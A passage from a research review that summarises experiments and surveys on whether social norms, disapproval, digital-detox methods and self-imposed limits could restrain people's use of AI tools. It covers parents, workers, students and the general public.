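The example explains why parents go on buying AI, but not why the warning left their willingness to pay almost unchanged. The mother should have been willing to pay $30 before the warning and only $25 after it. To explain this, Bursztyn and colleagues assume that skills are worth more when other people are skilled too. If AI wears down everybody's skills, a child loses less by losing her own. This could cancel out the fear of harm, but they did not test it.

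Peer use could also raise demand simply because parents take it as a sign that AI is good. To test this, the researchers told another 674 American parents that earlier surveys had found that either about 40% or about 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. Parents who heard the higher figure did not rate the chatbot significantly better, and they supported a ban about as often. This is evidence against the explanation, but the test could have missed a modest effect. Hearing 80% instead of 40% raised parents' own estimates of peer use by only 15 points, a quarter of the range considered in the main experiments.

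### What a warning can achieve

In the second main experiment, with 999 parents, warning parents about the risks of AI did reduce their willingness to pay, by $4.22, or nearly a fifth. A drop of about 24 percentage points in peer use would have had the same effect. This time the warning left out the sentence about AI's benefits. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that parents worry less about their child falling behind when nobody has just reminded them what AI can do. This is plausible, but the second experiment also included Canadian and British parents, so the missing sentence may not fully explain the different result. The first result is the safer guide to how parents would respond outside an experiment, because they hear about the benefits of AI from advertisements and from their own children.

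A campaign about lost skills may therefore do more to win support for a school rule than to change what families do at home. The researchers think information alone will not be enough, and that schools or parents will have to act together. However, the question about a ban was fairly vague. Parents were asked whether they would prefer a return to how students learned before AI, but were not told who would enforce this or what would happen to a student who broke the rule.

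The experiments also did not test warning parents as a group, which a real campaign could do. Each parent read the warning alone and had no reason to think that other parents had read it too. If a school warned all the parents of a class in the same room, each would know that the others had heard. They might then expect fewer classmates to use AI, and the study's estimates suggest that this would lower demand. The school could not truthfully claim that few teenagers use AI, because almost 95% of the American parents said that their teenager used it at least rarely. But it might be able to say that most don't use it often, since only 39% of these parents reported frequent use.

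There are several reasons to treat the dollar figures with caution. The parents came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and the researchers excluded the half who failed a question about how the payment method worked. Only one participant in a hundred received a prize. Parents also saw all four levels of peer use together, which may have led them to think their answers should differ. The researchers promised to apply whichever level was closest to actual use, but more than 70% of teenagers used AI in nearly every region, so the answers for 20% and 40% would almost never have been applied. The product was also an upgrade, and most of the families already had free AI, so turning it down usually would not have kept AI away from their children.

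### The social penalty for using AI

People who use AI at work can also be judged harshly for it. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. Employees expected others to see them as lazier, less diligent and less competent if they got help from AI than if they got it elsewhere. Participants did rate AI users worse than employees who had other help or none. In a hiring task with real money at stake, people who did not use AI hired AI users less often. An earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), outlines the project's main steps.

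The penalty does not seem to come from worse work. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed 1,026 engineers the same computer code and told some of them that its author had used AI. According to Dataconomy's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025), the engineers rated the code about equally good either way, but rated its author's competence at 6.18 instead of 6.80 on an 11-point scale when they believed that AI had helped.

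The same engineers penalised women more than men for using AI, taking off 0.83 points when they thought the author was a woman and 0.41 when they thought the author was a man. All the accounts show a larger penalty for women, but they differ on the penalty for men. Gai told HR Reporter that men were not penalised at all, while LeadDev reports a loss of 6% for men and 13% for women, rising to 26% when men who did not use AI judged women who did. A norm that people enforce by doubting others' competence will probably most affect those whose competence they already doubt, regardless of who relies on AI most.

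Disapproval also depends on the task. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises six experiments by Scott Claessens and two colleagues with 3,935 British participants. People thought worse of someone who used AI for a love letter, an apology or wedding vows than of someone who used it for code or a daily schedule. They saw the letter writer as less caring and less authentic, even if he had finished the text himself and was open about using AI. Claessens and colleagues think this is because effort shows that a person cares.

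This is some of the best evidence that a norm against AI already exists, but the norm is narrow. It could keep people writing their own apologies, though it would do much less to stop a company from automating its scheduling, which is closer to what worries people about gradual disempowerment. eWeek's *AI Adoption Barrier That Managers Might Overlook, Says Duke Researchers* reports that the penalty in Reif and colleagues' experiments also shrank when AI was useful for the task or when the manager used it. If so, disapproval will weaken as AI improves and more managers use it.

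A vignette experiment in *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) supports the same conclusion. British participants imagined that they had just joined a consulting firm and had prepared a report with help from either an AI tool or a senior analyst, and that the client hated it. They regretted using AI more than asking the analyst, but the difference was smaller if their colleagues or boss normally used AI. Someone who uses AI before it is common has more reason to blame herself for a failure than someone who follows common practice.

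However, disapproval may also come from people who use AI. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, a study with 1,030 participants, found that people rated family doctors who advertised their use of AI as less warm and less competent, and that younger participants penalised them more. An experiment with freelance workers shows that some people who use AI also penalise others for using it.

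### Do people use AI less, or just hide it?

People who fear disapproval for using AI can stop using it or hide that they use it, but only stopping limits their reliance on it. Reif and colleagues mention both possibilities, but their experiments on impressions and hiring do not show which is more common.

The clearest evidence that people use AI less under social pressure comes from *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025). Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online job market, to sort blurred pictures into categories such as bear, bottle or truck. Workers chose a category, then saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it if it differed from theirs. A personnel specialist would later score the workers, and a good score improved their chance of another job at twice the pay. She saw how accurate each worker had been, and for some workers she also saw how often they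 had switched to the AI's answer.

When workers knew that the specialist could see this, they switched less often (in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%) and were less accurate (76.4% instead of 79.1%). They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time and that the specialist had been told to judge them only on how accurate they would be next time. Almog told one group that he had assured the specialist of their strong records, but that made no difference. A follow-up suggests that the workers were mainly afraid of seeming to lack confidence in their own judgement.

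Their fear was reasonable. When Almog rehired some of the workers and had them rate one another, they penalised a person slightly more for three extra switches to the AI than for one wrong answer. They did this even though they would earn more with an accurate partner and had just used the same AI themselves. In a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants held back from relying on the AI even when nobody's opinion could affect their pay, and members of ethnic minorities did so more than white participants.

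Social pressure can therefore reduce the use of AI, but in this experiment it reduced use that would have helped. The freelancers already relied on the AI too little, since copying its every answer would have scored about 85%, and the pressure made their work worse. Half an hour of sorting pictures cannot show whether the pressure protected any skill. The effect was also modest. The pressure prevented about a seventh of all switches, even though the employer could count every switch.

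Most people who use a chatbot can hide it by closing the window. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), an interview study with 19 computing students, participants closed tabs and dimmed their screens, and one switched tabs out of embarrassment when a professor was near. Eight said they felt comfortable talking about their use only in certain company, such as with close friends or people who were openly using AI. Students like these can follow a norm against AI use in public and ignore it in private.

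Larger studies have tried to measure how much people hide. In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (2024), Nguyen and Goto used a list experiment. Each student reports how many items on a list apply to them, but not which ones, so no one has to admit to cheating. Only half of the lists include cheating with AI, and the difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who cheat this way. Nguyen and Goto found that Vietnamese undergraduates concealed AI cheating when asked about it directly. But cheating breaks a rule as well as a norm, so the students may have feared punishment more than shame.

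In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas looked for shame by asking 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago about their own and their peers' use of AI. About 60% said they used it, but the students' estimate for their peers was 90%. The two figures should be close, according to the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use?*, because the students are one another's peers. Ling and colleagues then asked a second group of undergraduates to explain the gap, and many pointed to shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work.

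The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, gives another possible reason for the gap. Students see chatbots on laptop screens and hear people talk about them, so they may overestimate how many others use AI, as they often overestimate how much others drink. The wording may also matter, since by the outlet's account 90% of students believed that "the average student" used AI. If 60% of students use AI, the average student is a user, and everyone could truthfully have said so. Both possibilities weaken the gap as evidence that students hide their AI use.

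Publishing the true figure would relieve the pressure to use AI if students overestimate their peers' use, but might add to it if they are hiding their own. In either case, these students seem to believe that other people look down on AI use but mostly use it anyway. By Bicchieri's account, a norm needs people to expect that others will follow it, and these students don't expect others to avoid AI. They therefore have reason to feel ashamed of using it and to keep up with the others in secret.

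Employers and teachers could respond by requiring people to disclose their use of AI. But if the penalty for using it stays the same, people have a reason to lie. *Shadow AI thrives under punitive social evaluation*, which reports three studies of a mock job application with 1,678 applicants and 477 evaluators, argues that harsh judgement encourages hidden use. Disclosure would be easier if colleagues objected only to certain uses, such as submitting work that the person cannot explain. In these experiments, however, people marked others down for using AI at all, which gives careful users nearly as much reason to hide it as careless ones.

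### Cooperation when others may be using AI

If people cannot tell who uses AI, they may start to suspect everyone. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) studied how such suspicion affects groups, using an online experiment with 241 people from the University of Bonn's volunteer pool. The main comparison was among 161 people who were not allowed to use AI. Half of them knew that the rest of their group was under the same ban, while the others learned that some members might be allowed to use it.

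In the first game, each of four players had 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot paid every player 0.4 tokens, so it returned 1.6 to the group as a whole but only 0.4 to the player who gave it. Players who knew that nobody could use AI contributed 9.53 tokens on average. Those who thought that others might use it contributed 7.39, or 22% less.

The second game was about coordination. Players chose how many hours to put into a joint project, and the smallest contribution in the group determined what everyone earned from it. Putting in more than the others was a waste, but all four did best if everyone gave the maximum. When players could use AI, average effort fell by 18%, from 12.62 hours to 10.4. Atella-Suri and Kube had expected the possibility of AI use to help, since AI advice might lead people to the best outcome for all.

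Players also felt less close to group members who might be using AI. In the first game, the clearest change was that the contribution they thought others would consider proper fell from 8.64 tokens to 6.61. Norms depend on such beliefs, and these weakened even though nobody knew whether anyone had used AI. The players also had little basis for predicting what an AI would advise. When the researchers presented the first game to two chatbots 100 times each, ChatGPT recommended giving nothing 95 times and Gemini 43 times.

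Both drops in cooperation barely reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the players met only once, so they could not build trust or punish anyone. Unfairness may also have contributed to the drops, because a person who has to do without AI while others may use it has a reason to resent them, however she thinks AI will affect their choices. The experiment is therefore fairly similar to a class in which some students obey a ban on AI and suspect that the rest do not.

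Atella-Suri and Kube also asked players how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. In groups without AI, 73% said they would give more if the others did, as did 80% of the players who suspected AI use. The suspicious players raised their contributions less steeply than those in groups without AI, but they still wanted to do their share. If members could see each other's contributions, a group might therefore regain some of the cooperation it had lost to suspicion.

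## Trials of digital detox

Even if a group agrees to use AI less, each member still has to go without it when it would help. The closest evidence on whether people can do this comes from trials of digital detox, a deliberate period of using a digital product less or not at all. These trials are about phones and social media, so they can show how well people cope with giving up something tempting, but not what they would lose by giving up AI.

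*Digital detox* (Radtke, Apel and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to about 2012 and uses it only for voluntary breaks, which excludes phone bans by schools, parents or employers. The paper reviews 21 studies, most with students, and finds no consistent pattern. Some breaks improved well-being, while others made no difference or did harm.

In a typical trial, researchers ask volunteers how they feel and then randomly tell half of them to stay off social media for a week or two. The other half, the control group, carry on as usual, and everyone answers the same questions again at the end. The control group matters because moods change anyway. Brown and Kuss (2020), in *Fear of Missing Out, Mental Wellbeing, and Social Connectedness*, asked 61 people to abstain for seven days and found that their well-being improved, but the study had no control group. Schwarz and colleagues included one in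 *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects*. People who gave up Instagram for a week became less depressed, but they did not improve significantly more than people who kept using it.

A trial like this can show whether people feel better when they abstain and whether they can keep it up. Researchers mix up the two when they exclude participants who gave in. Suppose 100 people agree to quit social media for two weeks. Forty succeed, and their well-being rises by 5 points on a 100-point scale. The other 60 are back within a day or two and gain nothing, so the average gain across everyone asked to quit is only 2 points. A school that wants its pupils to cut down should expect something closer to 2. Even the 5 points may overstate the benefit of quitting, because the people who managed it may have been less busy or less unhappy than the others and might have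 improved anyway.

### Whether people feel better

Four meta-analyses, each averaging the results of many trials, reached different conclusions about breaks from social media. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (Lemahieu and colleagues, 2025) found no significant effect. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) and *Am I Happier Without You?* (Liu, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) both found a small benefit, as did *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (2025), which covers only depression.

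| Meta-analysis | Studies | People | What participants did | Outcome | Average benefit (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemahieu and colleagues | 10 | 4,674 | Gave up social media | Mood, life satisfaction | None significant |
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 | 5,544 | Gave it up or cut down | Well-being | 0.17 |
| Liu, Mohamad and colleagues | 20 | 10,106 | Gave it up, cut down or had therapy | Well-being | 0.23 |
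| *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* | 10 | 1,491 | Gave it up or cut down | Depression | 0.25 |

If 100 people were lined up from most to least depressed, the largest effect of a break, 0.25 standard deviations, would move someone in the middle past about ten of the others. In a similar line for well-being, an effect of 0.17 standard deviations would move that person past about seven. Burnell and colleagues call the well-being result "weak support" for restricting social media.

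The four results are closer than they look. Lemahieu and colleagues could not distinguish the average effect from zero, but this doesn't prove that it is zero, and they studied only complete abstinence and its effects on everyday moods and life satisfaction. The depression review included a trial that recruited only people who already had symptoms and therefore had more room to improve. That trial found the largest effect, 0.86, although leaving out any single trial changes the review's average only a little.

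Liu, Mohamad and colleagues counted therapy as a kind of detox, which raised their average. Programmes with counselling or cognitive behavioural therapy had an effect of 0.47, compared with 0.22 for giving up social media and 0.12 for cutting down. In an older review, Plackett, Blyth and Schartau's *The Impact of Social Media Use Interventions on Mental Well-Being* (2023), five of the six therapy studies found an improvement, compared with four of the other 17. Therapy may have helped these people for reasons that had little to do with social media. The average in *Am I Happier Without You?* is probably also less certain than it seems, because it treats 56 results from 20 trials as independent. At least nine of the trials supplied results on both good and bad feelings, often from the same people.

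The trials don't settle whether cutting down or quitting makes people feel better. The depression review found a benefit of 0.33 in the seven trials of cutting down and no significant benefit in the three trials of quitting, while Liu, Mohamad and colleagues found the larger effect for quitting. The difference between the two methods was not significant in either review.

The length of the break might explain more. *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* (Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an earlier meta-analysis that had found no effect. Breaks of less than a week made people feel worse, by 0.18 standard deviations, while longer ones made them feel better, by 0.16. Averaging the two could give a result near zero. Short breaks may feel worse because the first days are the hardest, and *Engaging in physical activity instead of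 (over)using the smartphone* describes an early phase of craving among people who cut their phone use by an hour a day. However, neither Lemahieu and colleagues nor the depression review found that length made a difference. In a trial by Collis and Eggers, participants limited social media to ten minutes a day for nine weeks, and neither their well-being nor their academic results improved.

People in all these trials know whether they are abstaining, so someone who signs up for a detox may report feeling better because she expects to. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by having everybody quit for at least a week. The researchers recruited nearly 20,000 Facebook users and more than 15,000 Instagram users before the 2020 American election, and paid a randomly chosen 27% of them to stay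 off for six weeks instead of one. The extra five weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. If 100 people were ranked by emotional state, a gain of that size would move someone in the middle past about two others. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested.

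This is much less than the averages in the three favourable reviews. The result deserves a lot of weight because the experiment was larger than all the trials in any of those reviews together, and because Meta, which owns both platforms, could see who had logged in. But participants gave up only one platform each, and during an unusually tense period. A break from social media probably makes the average person feel slightly better, but that alone is unlikely to make people keep it up.

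Mood is also a poor measure of what restraint in using AI is supposed to protect, since a student might feel worse during a month without chatbots and still learn more.

### Whether people keep it up

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, asked people to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks, using an app that also recorded whether the block was on. Calls and text messages still worked, and participants could go online with a laptop or tablet. Of the 467 people who agreed, 266 set up the app, and 119 kept the block on for at least ten of the 14 days. Even among volunteers, adherence was about 25%.

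Average phone use still fell by almost half, from 314 minutes a day to 161. Many people who missed the ten-day target had probably blocked the internet for part of the time. The figures cover only people who stayed in the study, and about a third dropped out before the end. Two weeks after the block ended, the first group to try it averaged 265 minutes a day, so about a third of the reduction remained.

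Participants reported better well-being and mental health and did better on a computer test of sustained attention. Castelo and colleagues compare the gain in attention to reversing ten years of age-related decline. No other trial here comes as close to measuring a mental skill, though paying attention during a simple test is very different from being able to write an essay. Those who dropped out had worse mental health and weaker attention at the start, so the people who most needed help may have been the least able to use it.

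Adherence was far higher in the Facebook and Instagram experiments. On a typical day, between 15% and 20% of the people who were paid to stay away used the platform, compared with about 90% of the control group. The paid participants could log back in at any time, but they would lose $150 if they did. They also had to give up only one platform, and had already said they would do so for $25 a week. Of the 10.6 million Facebook users who received an invitation, fewer than one in 200 agreed to take part and completed the enrolment survey. A public appeal without payment could not be relied on to produce adherence anywhere near as high.

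Losing the $150 worked much like a sanction for breaking a norm, except that Meta detected every login. Friends or classmates who disapprove of AI can't watch one another that closely. The experiment suggests that people can abstain when they have enough to lose, but it is weaker evidence that mild disapproval would be enough.

Participants who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but only 9 fewer minutes on their phone's apps overall. Those who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day there, but moved essentially all of that time to other apps. These figures come from the roughly one quarter of participants who let the researchers track their phones for long enough. Someone who gives up one chatbot could switch to another just as easily, so a norm against AI would have to cover a task, such as writing a first draft, rather than a particular product.

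### Habit and self-control

People may fail to cut down because they don't really want to, or because they want to but give in. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment designed to measure how much social media use comes from giving in. Nearly 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

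The researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. These participants used the apps 39% less, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, about four fifths of that reduction had gone, but they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, or 8%. Economists call this lasting effect habit formation, meaning that how much people do something today affects how much they want to do it later.

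Other participants got a tool that let them set a daily limit for each app and closed the app once they reached it. A new limit took effect only the following day, so they had to choose it before they were tempted. Although nobody was paid to use the tool, 89% did. Participants' app use fell by 16% over 12 weeks, with no sign of the effect fading. They were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, which suggests they expected to give in to temptation without it.

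Allcott, Gentzkow and Song combined both results in an economic model and estimated that participants would have used social media 31% less, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no trouble with self-control. The estimated reduction was less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The 31% depends on the model's assumptions, but participants' willingness to pay for limits is harder to explain without a self-control problem.

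Many people kept underestimating how much they would use the apps. The original paper, *Digital Addiction* (2022), describes them as partly unaware of their lack of self-control. Self-imposed limits can't do much for people who think they don't need them.

AI use could work similarly, since a person who intends to write her own report may still open a chatbot late at night. If practice makes unaided work easier, cutting down could also get easier over time, and someone who has relied on AI for years could find it especially hard to start. The social media experiment makes this plausible, but it did not involve skills that people lose without practice.

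### Willpower, blocks, limits and defaults

The least intrusive approach is to ask people to use their devices less. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial in which some participants gave up their phones for a week while others used them for an hour less each day. Both groups felt better than the control group, but four months later the benefits were stronger and steadier among those who had only cut down. A modest target may more easily become a routine. However, the participants estimated their own phone use, which people are bad at doing.

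Tools that restrict phone use reduce the need for willpower. The strict block in Castelo and colleagues' trial cut phone use more than the limits in the American experiment did, but most people did not keep it on for long enough. Far more people used the limits, which they had chosen themselves. The two trials had different participants and blocked different things, which makes their results hard to compare directly.

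In *Social media restriction pilots* (2026), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had families with children aged 13 to 17 try one of three restrictions for a month. Families were least likely to follow a limit of 15 minutes a day on each app, partly because it cut off conversations. Adherence was high among families who removed the apps altogether, but they found this too extreme to continue. A curfew from 9pm to 7am was the easiest to enforce and the restriction families were most likely to keep after the study. However, it changed daytime use very little, and many teenagers made up for it by using their phones more just before or after. In all three groups, some teenagers switched to laptops or old phones.

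Researchers did not assign these families at random or measure their use, and some families switched to a restriction they found easier. The parents were also setting rules for their children. But the curfew's popularity fits the idea that people find it easier to keep a boundary than to count minutes. A similar boundary for homework might be that nobody opens a chatbot before finishing a first draft. Parents and classmates could check that more easily than whether a student had used AI "too much".

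Any limit also has to deal with exceptions. People who can never lift a limit may abandon the tool the first time they really need the app. But a limit they can lift with one tap hardly restrains them. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song randomly gave participants different versions of the tool. Some could extend a limit at once, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others could not extend it at all. The delay is meant to give temptation time to pass while still letting people use the app when they really need it. Most built-in phone tools let people override a limit immediately, and the researchers say the right delay is still an open question.

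They also suggest that phones could come with limits already switched on, which users could change or turn off. This would reach people who never look for such a setting. The experiment did not test it, and the 89% who used limits had first gone through a survey that helped them choose one. Similarly, a chatbot for schools could give hints unless the student asks for a full answer, much like the GPT Tutor in the Turkish experiment. But the company that makes the chatbot has to choose that default, or a school or government has to require it, because users can't set it for everyone by approving or disapproving of one another.

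### What carries over to AI

People use social media mostly in their free time, while many use AI to get work done. The detox trials largely avoided disrupting work. Castelo and colleagues did not restrict computers, so an office worker could do her job as before during the two weeks her phone was blocked. In the British pilots, however, the curfew interfered with homework platforms, and some teenagers lost access to revision videos on TikTok. Parents could lift a social media restriction for homework, but the same exception would defeat a limit on AI that is meant to restrict its use for homework.

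The experiments on learning involved AI, but the researchers decided when it was available, so the results don't show whether students would have chosen not to use it. A trial of abstaining from AI would have to measure both adherence and learning. It would need to record use of every chatbot on every device, test people's skill without AI months later, and measure their output in the meantime.

Detox trials may also make abstaining look harder than it would be under a norm, because they usually take one person offline while her friends stay on. *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being* points out that someone who leaves social media can miss news from her sports team or workplace if everyone else there expects to reach her online. The teenagers in the British pilots felt cut off for the same reason, and they were more willing to accept restrictions that applied to everybody.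 Allcott and colleagues warn that the effects of leaving Facebook or Instagram could differ if many users left together. In Bursztyn and colleagues' experiments, students wanted less money to leave TikTok when others were asked to leave too.

When people give up AI together, they avoid only some of the disadvantages of giving it up alone. Suppose a student needs two hours to write an essay with a chatbot and four without. If only she gives it up, she spends two more hours and may still get a lower mark than her classmates. If the whole class gives it up, she no longer falls behind, but the essay still takes four hours. The extra time may be worth it for her, because that is when she learns to write. But a translator who is paid a fixed price per page and also takes twice as long without AI would earn half as much, however many colleagues gave it up too, unless they could all raise their prices.

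The limits of individual detoxes have led some researchers to consider group ones. Adrian Ward, who worked on the trial that blocked mobile internet, suggests in McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone* that a company could let its employees vote on whether to use a blocking app. Employees would at least learn from the vote what their colleagues want, which could start a norm. The trial did not test this. In Bradford, in northern England, researchers are planning a randomised trial that restricts social media for entire school classes. It should give a better idea of how much easier it is for teenagers to stay off social media when their friends do too.

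## Surveys: who limits AI use now, and why

In the detox trials, researchers had to recruit people to abstain, and sometimes pay them. Surveys can show how many people already limit their use of AI without being asked, and whether social norms are part of the reason.

The polling company Deltapoll questioned 2,055 British adults in June 2026. According to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 42% said they deliberately limited their AI use. The most common reason, which 29% chose, was concern about privacy, security and compliance. Another 22% preferred to keep working the way they already did.

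Someone who says she limits her AI use may never open a chatbot, or may use one all day but keep her medical records out of it. In *AI*, the full report on the survey, Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues found that members of Gen Z were more likely than older people both to use AI regularly and to limit their use. Limits on what people share with AI may do little about overreliance. A worker who keeps client data away from a chatbot can still have it write all her reports, and a more private chatbot would remove her reason for withholding the data.

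American figures on people who avoid chatbots altogether are clearer. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 51% never used one (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Why don't people use chatbots?*). The share was 34% among adults under 30 and 77% among those aged 65 and over. Pew asked the non-users about five possible reasons. The last column below converts the percentage of non-users who called each a major reason into a share of all adults.

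| Reason for not using chatbots | A reason | A major reason | Major reason, share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 83% | 60% | 31% |
| Worried about personal information | 79% | 54% | 28% |
| Don't trust the accuracy | 76% | 45% | 23% |
| Don't know how to use them | 55% | 29% | 15% |
| Others would judge them | 14% | 3% | 2% |

The bottom row, which is the most relevant to social norms, shows that hardly anyone gives fear of judgement as a major reason for avoiding chatbots, even though experiments found a social penalty for using AI. The figure probably understates social pressure, because people dislike admitting that they care what others think, and those who respond to disapproval by hiding their use don't count as non-users. Still, the true figure would have to be many times higher for disapproval to explain much of the 51%.

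### Disliking AI and using it anyway

Many people with a low opinion of AI still use it. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. In one by Pew, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. A poll in October was an exception, with views almost evenly divided. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that 35% of the people who viewed AI unfavourably still reported using it.

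The gap between opinion and use is clearest among young people. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) covers more than 1,500 people aged 14 to 29. In one year, the share who said AI made them angry rose from 22% to 31%, and the share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22%. Yet about half used AI at least weekly in both years, and the share who never used it was 19%, statistically no different from the year before. If worsening opinion were creating a norm of restraint, use should have dropped somewhat by now. The anger may have prevented an increase, since older people's use grew over the same period, but the survey can't show that.

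Even regular users of AI have doubts about its effect on them. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports an Elon University poll in which 39% of people who use language models felt they were becoming too dependent on them for answers, and 39% felt at times that they were cheating. The feeling of cheating suggests that people recognise some standard they are falling short of. A norm would need to win these users over, and so far the feeling has not stopped them from using the models.

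The Institute for Family Studies' *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* reports that 75% of 2,000 American parents polled in July 2026 supported a pause on introducing AI into schools, and 25% opposed it. The institute campaigns on technology and the family, and the two figures add up to 100%, so no parents were counted as undecided. If taken at face value, the result is evidence that parents support a rule. It doesn't show that they keep chatbots away from their children at home, and many parents with similar views in the willingness-to-pay experiments didn't do so. Gallup found that children whose parents often used AI used it more themselves, so parents' habits may matter more than their opinions.

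### Use is still growing

Gallup's workplace surveys regularly measured AI use during 2026. The table combines February figures from Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, second-quarter figures from Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, and August figures from Gallup's online tracker.

| Share of US employees | February | Second quarter | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work at least a few times a year | 50% | 52% | 53% |
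| Use it at least a few times a week | 28% | 30% | 32% |
| Use it daily | 13% | 15% | 16% |
| Say their employer has integrated AI | 41% | 47% | 49% |

Over six months, the share of employees who said their organisation had brought in AI rose by eight percentage points, while the share who used it at all rose by three. This is some evidence that workers are reluctant to use AI, but it also gives reason to doubt that individual restraint will slow gradual disempowerment, because firms are adopting AI without waiting for reluctant workers.

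Polls of the general public also show AI use rising. Rainie and Anderson put weekly use at 65% in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2025. Navigator Research found 56% in October, up seven points from the previous December. Heavy use has risen most steeply. In *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, a short analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Edelman reports that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August.

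In Navigator's polls, however, the share of people who never use AI stayed at about 22% while weekly use rose. Most of that growth must have come from occasional users who began to use AI more often. This is a problem for a norm of moderation, which would have to influence these people.

### Four kinds of people who hold back

Surveys tend to put everyone who avoids AI into one category, although people avoid it for very different reasons.

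Some people are simply uninterested in AI. The Washington Post's *The people who refuse to use AI* quotes a nonprofit worker in Alaska who can type his own email faster than he can explain to a chatbot what it should say. He doesn't need a norm to avoid AI, and he might start using it as soon as it saved him time.

Others are cautious. Fortune (2026) describes a lawyer who tried AI for legal research and found that even tools built for legal work made things up. More reliable software could change her mind, just as better privacy could reassure many of the British respondents.

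A third group doesn't use AI because they can't get it or don't know how to use it. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) summarises Census Bureau data from June 2025, in which household use rose with income, from 40% among families with incomes under $25,000 to 77% among those earning $150,000 or more. Some of this gap reflects the kinds of jobs people do, so it overstates how many people want AI but can't have it.

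Some people avoid AI on principle, and some writers call them AI vegans. Georgia Tech's essay *‘AI Veganism’* matches three common motives for veganism with reasons for avoiding AI. Just as vegans object to how farms treat animals, people who avoid AI are angry that companies trained it on artists' work without consent. Both groups also worry about the environment and their own health, and for those avoiding AI, the health worry is that they will lose the ability to think for themselves. A 16-year-old in the Washington Post's report turns AI down even when her teachers allow it, because she thinks learning to do your own work is part of growing up.

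Only principled abstention resembles a social norm, and only loosely, because some abstainers would refuse AI whatever anybody else did. But people who think using AI is wrong are also likely to disapprove when others use it, and a norm needs people like that, with a threshold of zero in Granovetter's terms, to get started.

### How many abstain on principle?

Pew's survey doesn't show how many people avoid AI on ethical grounds, because none of its five reasons was an ethical one. Gallup's February survey of 23,717 employees comes closer. Kemp reports in *AI in the Workplace* that where employers provided AI tools, 43% of the staff who never used them said they were ethically opposed to using them. The equivalent share of all staff depends on how many never use the tools. Among employees without management duties in these workplaces, 46% used AI frequently, so the other 54% includes both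 occasional users and non-users. If all of that 54% were non-users, ethical objectors who abstain would make up 23% of these employees (0.54 × 0.43). If half were, which is only a guess, the share would be about 12%.

The Gen Z survey gives a similar figure, reached in a different way. Of the 19% who never used AI, 59% said it made them angry, which is 11% of the whole age group.

Both estimates are probably too high. People who are angry about AI may not object to it on principle, and employees could choose ethical opposition alongside other reasons, so it may not have been what kept them away. A quarter of the employees who used AI occasionally also said they were ethically opposed to it, which suggests that the objection is often too mild to stop people from using it. Between a few percent and a tenth of adults seems a reasonable guess. That would still compare well with the share of Americans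 who are vegan, which the Georgia Tech essay puts at no more than 4%. But avoiding chatbots has so far been much easier than giving up meat, milk and eggs.

Whether a tenth is enough depends on everyone else's thresholds, which these surveys didn't measure, and on where the abstainers are. Ten abstainers in a class of 30 could set the norm, but the 16-year-old in the Washington Post's report said few students at her school had strong views on AI.

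### When AI is hard to avoid

In the King's survey, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to. One reason is that companies build it into products people already use. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about 60% of US adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, while 49% ever use a chatbot. So at least 11% of adults read AI summaries but never use chatbots, which is roughly a fifth of the people in Pew's survey who never use chatbots.

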